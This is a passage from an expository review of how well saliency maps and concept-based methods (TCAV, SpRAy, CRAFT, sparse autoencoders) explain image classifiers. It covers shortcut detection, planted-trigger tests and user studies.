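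Two further tests used one network at a time. Pasting an object over part of a scene slightly lowers the scene network's accuracy, so the covered region should become less important. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient showed this drop most often. In the other test, Yang and Kim adjusted a pasted dog until it barely changed any class score. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still clearly changed the region's importance in over 80% of the images. This test is a little unfair, because the dog could leave the scores unchanged by adding equal evidence for and against a class. Highlighting the dog would then be correct.

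The plain gradient did well on these two tests but poorly on the comparison between networks, so even closely related tests on the same kind of image can rank the methods differently.

### When the answer depends on several objects

Yang and Kim's networks each had one thing to look for. Kim and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a network combines several. Their images were 64 by 64 pixels and black, apart from up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The labels followed one of seven rules. Two were simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five involved more than one object, as in these examples:

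- Answer 1 if both boxes are present, and 0 otherwise.
- If the small box is present, answer 1 if the large box is there too and 0 if it isn't. If the small box is absent, answer 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

For each rule, the researchers trained a small convolutional network and tested it on new images with every relevant combination of objects. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, so its behaviour matched the rule. They then calculated the share of each map's total attribution that fell on the objects that mattered, and counted the map as a success if that share was more than half.

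Under the simple rules, most of the ten methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded for every combination of objects under both rules. Adding an irrelevant object to the image shifted some of the attribution to that object, although the rule had not changed.

All the methods did worse when several objects mattered. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT barely reached the pass mark on average, and Grad-CAM dropped further. With one exception, no method succeeded for every combination under any of the five complex rules. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a viewer could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

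The black background probably makes gradient times input and integrated gradients look better than they are, because they can give black pixels no attribution and so highlight only the objects. A plain gradient map can give black pixels attribution, and the large box covers only 2.4% of the image, so even faint speckle over the rest could add up to more than the attribution inside the box. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below the pass mark, even under the simple rules.

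Under some of the rules, the reason for an answer can also be an object missing from the image, which no pixel can show. If the network requires both boxes, an image with only the large box gets a 0 because the small one is missing. Kim and colleagues list no object to highlight in this case. That is fair to the methods, but it means that a perfect map would leave out the reason for the answer.

### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

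People often use saliency maps to look for shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In their 2020 debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues pasted birds onto sky and dogs onto bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network learned the shortcut and classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them in training.

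One test compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. The similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.08 for the other two. A second comparison adjusted the ideal map to each method's own map of an empty background, and every method then scored at least 0.78. One method's score rose from 0.075 to 0.98, so the second comparison is generous. Still, the maps mostly highlighted the background, as they should.

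The methods were less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared each affected image's map with the one it had when the label was correct. The two maps were very similar for every method, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined shortcuts less obvious than the sky behind a bird. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to every training image of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes switched the network's answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

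The table shows how similar the maps of tagged images were to an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

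The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they also tend to highlight it when the network ignores it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the network that ignored it than in the one that depended on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even on images that contained it.

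Someone who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps of such images and concluded that the methods do not reveal the problem. The evidence is clearest for guided backpropagation, whose maps had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. For the other methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ between the networks. But a person who has only the faulty network can't make this comparison, and the maps of two sound networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from faulty and sound networks, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some methods can detect unknown shortcuts.

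### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans in a ResNet-50. Trojans are hidden rules that make a network give a particular answer when an image contains a trigger. For example, pasting a smiley face anywhere in a photograph produced the answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans 98.0% of the time. The triggers covered 64 by 64 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, so they were easy to see.

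This should be an easy test for saliency maps because the association is strong, the trigger is in the image, and an ideal map would mark its location. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods on 100 images with each of two networks. They measured the correlation between each map and the trigger's location, and included an edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though the plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did somewhat better than it on average.

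The measure can underrate how well methods that produce mixed signs locate triggers. Suppose a map is zero outside the trigger and has equal numbers of +1 and −1 inside it. It highlights exactly the right pixels, but its correlation with the trigger's location is 0 because the signs cancel. Occlusion suits a large, compact trigger, but Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

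The test also gives the user images that already contain the trigger, and no map could reveal it without them. Casper and colleagues therefore tried methods that generate images from scratch that make the classifier give a chosen answer. After seeing such images, 1,000 survey participants tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. With the best single method, they chose correctly less than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

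### Predicting answers on new images

An imperfect map could still teach people something about the network. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) proposes a human-centred way to evaluate explanations. As its title implies, people who understand a network should be able to predict its answers, so the obvious test is whether they can.

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) ran this test in *It Takes Two to Tango*, using a network that answers questions about photographs, such as "What room is this?", by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each participant guessed the network's answers to one question about 100 photographs. For the first 50, some participants saw the network's answer after each guess. In the test on the last 50, people who had received this feedback predicted the exact answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for people who had not. Always guessing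 the network's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%.

People evidently learned a good deal about the network from fifty examples, but adding Grad-CAM maps or the network's own attention maps to the feedback brought no significant improvement. When people predicted whether the network would be right or wrong, feedback raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points, and the maps again added nothing significant. The participants given maps also had them for the test photographs, so they didn't even have to carry anything over from one image to another.

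Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, added a direct test of transfer. They recruited 280 people across all conditions, some of whom saw maps only for the first 50 photographs. These people did not predict the network's answers for the last 50 significantly better than those who had received only feedback. The groups were small (in the 2017 study, 14 people for each task and type of map), so a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but one as large as the benefit of feedback would probably have shown up.

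The maps did contain useful information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict when the question-answering network would fail. It was right 73.1% of the time when given the question and the Grad-CAM map, and 65% when ordinary image features replaced the map. But this network learned from about 81,000 examples, while people had 50. The researchers remark that they easily imagined nonexistent patterns in the maps when they tried the task themselves.

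The best evidence that maps can help with new images comes from Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They asked 64 people whether a VGG-16 classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For every photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples: six where the classifier had correctly detected the animal, three where it had missed the animal and three where it had detected one that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph.

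People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and people without them 55.1%. The difference is just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. The two groups' confidence did not differ. Someone who always answered "yes" would have been right on 10 of the 14 photographs, or 71%, which is better than either group. Participants could not have known this, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about when the classifier fails. They predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but fewer than half of its errors of either kind.

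The maps had a much larger effect on which features people thought the classifier used. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of those mentioned by people who saw maps and 54.6% of those mentioned by people who didn't. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that contrast or lighting may also affect the classifier's answer, and that maps may draw people's attention away from such general properties.

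Other kinds of map might have made the task easier. The study used layer-wise relevance propagation with α = 2 and β = 1, and Sixt and colleagues found that maps made with these settings depend very little on the class.

### Judging what a network relies on

Predicting answers is hard, so some studies use an easier task. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, a method for testing whether a network uses a given concept. It also describes an experiment in which networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. In one version, the caption always named the correct class, and in another it was a random word. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed whether they relied more on the picture or the caption.

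Fifty people then looked at saliency maps made with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, four images at a time, and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not. Participants saw the same images that the maps explained, so their errors did not come from applying the maps to other images.

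In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not fit to sell) to 5 (definitely fit). With plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both classifiers. People rejected classifiers with wrong training labels or randomised weights more firmly, but mainly because they could see the predicted breeds were wrong.

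The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people and told only half of them about possible shortcuts. A classifier that relied on a shortcut got a median rating of 4 from people who saw no explanation and 3 from people who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The researchers conclude that the maps were ineffective because a 3 is not a rejection. This seems slightly harsh, since the maps did make people more doubtful, and sound classifiers still got a 4. Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty classifier, with a median of 2, and only when they had been told about the shortcuts.

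All the saliency methods in these experiments date from 2017 or earlier, so the results leave open whether newer maps would help people more.

### Where maps did help

In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, recounted by Alqaraawi and colleagues, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants first saw ten of its predictions and said whether they trusted it. They trusted it less after seeing LIME explanations that highlighted the snow. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad ratings in the 2020 dog-breed study also suggest that explanations can lower trust, although that experiment had no group without maps.

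Snow and bamboo are easier to spot than most things a classifier might rely on, because they are visible in the images people examine, occupy a region separate from the animal and have everyday names. The task was also easier, since people only had to decide whether to distrust the classifier. A map that highlights the background is enough reason for distrust, but it doesn't show how the classifier would label a wolf on grass. In the study with cats and horses, the maps mostly highlighted parts of the animal, where people expect the evidence to be. The maps therefore gave people no reason for suspicion and little help in predicting which animals the classifier would miss.

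Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise using saliency maps to check for a visible shortcut that is already suspected. The images should contain the suspected cue, and the map should be computed for the class that the cue favours. Since maps from their networks without the shortcut also highlighted the tag, it makes sense to remove the tag as well and see whether the prediction changes.

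## Combining many maps into a claim about the classifier

Checking for a suspected shortcut takes only a handful of images, but a shortcut that nobody suspects may be found only after someone has looked through thousands of maps and noticed what some of them have in common. Researchers have tried to make this easier by clustering or averaging the maps of many images, or by replacing pixels with concepts, such as stripes, which can appear anywhere in the frame.

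### Clustering the maps of one class

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, look for groups of images whose maps are bright in similar places. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. The method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), takes a trained classifier and many images of one class:

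1. Compute a map for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
2. Shrink each map to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the pattern of links, and assign each map to one.
5. Look at images from each group and work out what they share.

Step 4 uses the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ holds the strength of the link between each pair of maps and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the total strength of each map's links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of groups with no links between them. For four maps that form two pairs, each joined by a link of strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The large jump after the second value still indicates two groups. SpRAy uses a rescaled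 version of this matrix.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL photographs, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. The latter is an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and feeds them to a linear model. The two classifiers recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively, according to the paper's preprint. SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted a source tag, the small copyright notice on about a fifth of the horse photographs.

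Editing the photographs confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. The classifier no longer recognised a horse when the researchers erased the tag, and it called a sports car a horse when they added one. Erasing the tag hardly changed the neural network's answers, however.

SpRAy's finding in the neural network demonstrates the method better than the tag does, because the team already knew about the tag from looking at individual maps. The network needs square images, so the programmers had padded the rest by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane images, the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting maps for all 20 classes by hand. An experiment also supports the finding, since changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

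Both discoveries involve cues with a nearly fixed position. The Fisher vector classifier has separate inputs for different parts of the image, which makes it easy to learn a cue in one corner. Hinns and Martens object that SpRAy groups maps by position rather than by meaning, so a watermark whose position varied between images would probably produce several groups. This happened mildly in the horse results, where the tag formed one group for portrait photographs and another for landscape ones.

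SpRAy also depends on the quality of the maps. For the neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives maps that depend very little on the class. A cluster of such maps may describe what the early layers pass on instead of what decides between "aeroplane" and "bird". The padding experiment resolves this doubt for that one cue, but other clusters would need their own tests.

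### Averaging maps in a fixed layout

Averaging raw maps usually blurs or cancels the evidence, because objects move from photograph to photograph. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, avoid this by building images with a fixed layout. They arrange four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and compute a map for the class in the top-left cell. Their procedure, AggAtt, has three further steps:

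1. Calculate the share of each map's positive attribution that falls in the top-left cell.
2. Sort the maps by this share and divide them into six bins, with small bins for the best and worst 2%.
3. Average the maps in each bin.

The output is a row of six average maps, ordered from the best results to the worst. The small bins at the ends matter because most methods behave consistently on typical images but fail on a few, and a single average would hide those failures.

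In one version of the test, Rao and colleagues cut the connections between cells so that only the top-left photograph could affect the score. They put another photograph of the same class at the bottom right. Grad-CAM highlighted both, because it averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid. If a channel has the value 4 in both cells and gradients of 1 and 0, the average gradient is 0.5 and each cell gets 4 × 0.5 = 2. Gradient times input correctly assigned no importance to the disconnected cells.

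AggAtt therefore helps find systematic faults in a saliency method, but it is less informative about the classifier. When the cells are connected, the worst maps often highlight a neighbouring photograph with similar features. Rao and colleagues point out that the network may be using those features. In one grid with two breeds of dog, occlusion assigned importance to both dogs when explaining the score for one breed. Pooling thousands of maps cannot show whether such a highlight is an error of the method or an accurate account of the network.

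### Averaging by named part

Segment attribution tables, the method of Hinns and Martens, attach names to the pixels before averaging. A segmentation model outlines parts such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark" in each image, and the method calculates the average attribution inside each outline:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\, A(x,y)$$

Here $A$ is the saliency map, $M_i$ is 1 inside part $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the part. The method then takes the absolute value, ranks the parts within each image, and averages the values or ranks over many images. Averaging over a part's pixels instead of summing them keeps large parts from dominating. A watermark of 500 pixels with an average attribution of 0.0135 has a total of 6.75, while a body of 20,000 pixels with an average of 0.002 has a total of 40.

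In their main test, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. They varied the share of zebra training photographs with a watermark, then computed the tables on a test set in which every zebra photograph had one and no horse photograph did. The watermark stood out once about 15% of the zebra training photographs were marked. Accuracy on clean and marked test photographs stayed similar until the share passed 25%. At that point, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3 and the accuracy gap was 3.6 percentage points. With still more marked photographs, the rank improved to 1.5 and the gap reached 50 points.

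So the table may give an earlier warning than accuracy does. It also works when the cue's position changes between images, which would be difficult for SpRAy. But Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that maps can highlight a conspicuous tag even when it doesn't affect the network's output, and the early warnings came from networks whose accuracy hardly depended on the watermark. Removing the watermark and measuring how far the zebra score falls would distinguish a weak dependence from a false alarm.

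The more serious limitation is the list of part names. Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve parts typical of the class and edited the list. For the watermark test, they replaced "neck" with "watermark". Someone who didn't suspect a watermark probably wouldn't have made that change. The segmentation model can choose its own parts, but it may miss the important part or merge it with something else.

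Missing parts can also distort the ranking. In one version of the table, a part ranks last in any image where the segmentation model doesn't find it. A collar that ranks first in the 20 photographs that show one and last, at eleventh, in the other 80 has an average rank of 9. Six saliency methods largely agreed on the most important parts of a Chihuahua, with the eyes first, but Hinns and Martens warn that some of this agreement comes from how often the segmentation model detected each part.

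### A direction for stripes

TCAV, the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, uses example pictures instead of saliency maps. The user supplies pictures of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. The method runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the concept pictures. Because $v$ can involve every unit in the layer, it suits a concept that no single channel encodes.

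For each zebra photograph $x$, TCAV then measures whether the zebra score rises when the layer's activations $a$ move slightly in this direction:

$$D_v(x) = \nabla_a S_{\text{zebra}} \cdot v$$

This quantity is called the directional derivative. With two activations, a vector of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1), it is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more "striped" activation would raise the score. For another photograph with a gradient of (1, −1), it is −0.2. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the derivative is positive:

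$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra images with } D_v(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra images}}$$

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the score is 0.8. The score describes the whole set of photographs, regardless of where the stripes are in each one.

The score depends on the signs of the derivatives, not their size. If 80 derivatives were each 0.01 and the other 20 were each −5, the score would still be 0.8, although the average derivative would be about −0.99. A score of 0.8 is also less surprising than 80 heads in 100 coin tosses, because all 100 photographs are tested with the same vector. In the extreme case where only an average and a weighted sum follow the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so any vector with a nonzero derivative, even a meaningless one, gets a score of exactly 0 or 1.

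The TCAV paper therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and discards the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a large convolutional classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" consistently ranked first for zebras. Other results were also plausible, such as "red" for fire engines, and some exposed likely biases, such as "female" for aprons.

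However, every repeat of the test uses the same striped pictures. If most of them show fabrics, all 500 vectors may partly represent cloth. The paper illustrates how much a vector can pick up from its examples. A vector trained on pictures of chief executives ranked pinstripes highest when it was used to sort pictures of stripes. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that vectors from linear classifiers can be sensitive to the choice of examples and to outliers. It instead uses the difference between the average activations of the two sets, which is more robust but still depends on the pictures.

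A high TCAV score doesn't prove that the network used the stripes in these photographs, because the network might respond to a direction in which real photographs hardly vary. The score can also be low when the network did use the stripes, because saturation affects TCAV as it does a plain gradient map. If the zebra score has levelled off in a photograph with clear stripes, the derivative is 0 and the photograph doesn't count towards the TCAV score, even if removing the stripes would change the answer.

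In a controlled experiment with the networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, TCAV's scores tracked accuracy on pictures without captions. People could not infer that accuracy from saliency maps. The paper also reports that a network often graded mild diabetic eye disease as moderate, and that TCAV gave a high score for the mild grade to a type of lesion that doctors associate with the moderate one. This gives doctors a specific hypothesis about the error, which they could test by editing the lesions out of the images.

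### One map per channel

Concept relevance propagation keeps the heatmap but splits it up. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, modify LRP so that relevance flows back only through chosen channels:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, $z_j$ is the total of such contributions, and $m_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. If a "dog" score of 4 gets 3 from a fur channel and 1 from an eye channel, the method gives one map that adds up to 3 and another that adds up to 1.

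To find out what a channel represents, the researchers search a dataset for the images in which it is most relevant to a prediction. They use relevance rather than activation because a channel can respond strongly to something that has little effect on the prediction. A person then looks at these images and names the channel.

For one photograph of a safe, an LRP map for VGG-16 highlighted a band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Several channels were relevant there, including number 361, which seemed to respond to thin white lettering. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another. The network's confidence changed, but it could still recognise the safe without them. They then searched for other images where channel 361 mattered and found watermarks in several more classes, including mops, screws and can openers.

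The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so "watermark channel" is too narrow a name, and deleting the channel could damage legitimate classifications. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a concept often involves several channels. In another layer, four channels responded to buttons, but round-button channels counted for "remote control" and against "laptop", while a keyboard channel did the reverse.

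They also tested whether the explanations help people recognise a shortcut. They trained one network to rely on a thick black border and another to ignore it. Participants, 25 for each method, looked at explanations of images with the border and judged whether it had influenced the prediction:

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation, with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
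| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

This is a clear improvement, although participants still wrongly blamed the border more than a quarter of the time. Those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident and the least accurate. Participants knew which artefact to look for and judged the images in front of them, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations help people predict answers on new images.

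### Concepts that nobody has to supply

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extract concepts from the network's own activations. They take all the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and cut them into crops. They record the activations of each crop in a late layer as a row of a matrix $A$, then look for two smaller matrices with no negative entries whose product is close to it:

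$$A \approx U W^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept a crop contains. For example, if "blade" is (1, 0, 2) and "jeans" is (0, 3, 1), a crop with activations (2, 3, 5) contains two parts blade and one part jeans. For the class "chain saw", viewers interpreted the concepts as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer.

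Fel and colleagues criticise TCAV for relying on gradients, which get noisier further from the output. They measure importance by varying the amounts of the concepts and recording the effect on the class score. A concept's total Sobol index is the average share of the score's variation that remains when every other concept is held fixed. Suppose we switch two concepts on and off at random. If the score is 1 only when both are on, and 0 otherwise, each has an index of 0.67. If each concept adds 0.5 to the score independently, each has an index of 0.5. Unlike a heatmap, the index can therefore reflect interactions between concepts.

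CRAFT also produces a heatmap for each concept. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap did not reveal why. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which Fel and colleagues describe as dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling. In a user study, people learned from explained examples and then predicted the network's answers on new images. CRAFT significantly improved on earlier methods in two of three scenarios, which is more direct evidence of transfer than the border study provides.

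Varying a concept inside the network is an intervention, but it changes an approximate copy of the activations. The altered copy may not match any photograph, so the result is strongest when editing the photographs has the same effect. Viewers still choose the concept's name, and what they call "ski pants" might equally be "thick, pale fabric". Telling the two apart would require more images.

ConEx automates the naming with language and segmentation models, but it keeps a concept only if it occurs in enough of the class's images and overlaps sufficiently with the object. The source tag in the horse photographs would probably fail both requirements, so ConEx would leave it out, even though a person debugging the classifier needs to know about it. ConEx also blanks out each concept in an image and measures how much the class probability falls, but its class-level score averages the concept's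 heatmaps and does not include this measurement.

### Sparse autoencoders for vision models

A sparse autoencoder also learns its concepts from activations, usually without limiting itself to one class. This second network rewrites an activation vector $z$ as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct $z$. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026), which applies the method to a vision transformer, gives the steps as

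$$g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(z - b_d) + b_e\bigr), \qquad \tilde z = W_d\, g(z) + b_d$$

The first formula computes the features and the second computes the reconstruction $\tilde z$. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the layer, much like a concept vector, but nobody has to choose example pictures to find it. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the images in the dataset that activate it most.

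The method comes from work on language models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extends it to image encoders, image generators, and models that combine images with text. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers have used it to recover features for object parts, textures and other attributes, but lack good tests with known answers for complex images.

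*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of top images for a feature may not establish that the feature has any causal influence on the model's behaviour. For example, even if a feature's top images all show propellers, the classifier may not use that feature to recognise aircraft. *Concept-SAE* (2025) similarly criticises most work on vision models as passive, because researchers infer a feature's meaning from the images that strongly activate it but seldom test what the feature does.

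The direct test is to set the feature to zero, reconstruct the activations and run the rest of the classifier. The resulting score should be compared with the score from the full reconstruction, because the autoencoder's errors also change the score. For example, if the score is 8.0 with the original activations, 7.4 with the full reconstruction and 5.9 with the reconstruction without the feature, the feature accounts for 1.5 and reconstruction error for 0.6. Repeating this over many photographs gives an estimate of how much the class depends on the feature, regardless of how the feature is labeled.

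It remains difficult to establish what an individual concept represents, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) calls this a central challenge for all concept-based methods. Some recent work changes a feature and has a language model summarise the effect, which saves human effort but makes the explanation depend on a second model's interpretation. An experiment could show that a feature raises the "airliner" score in thousands of photographs and still leave open whether the feature represents propellers, engines or any round object under a wing.
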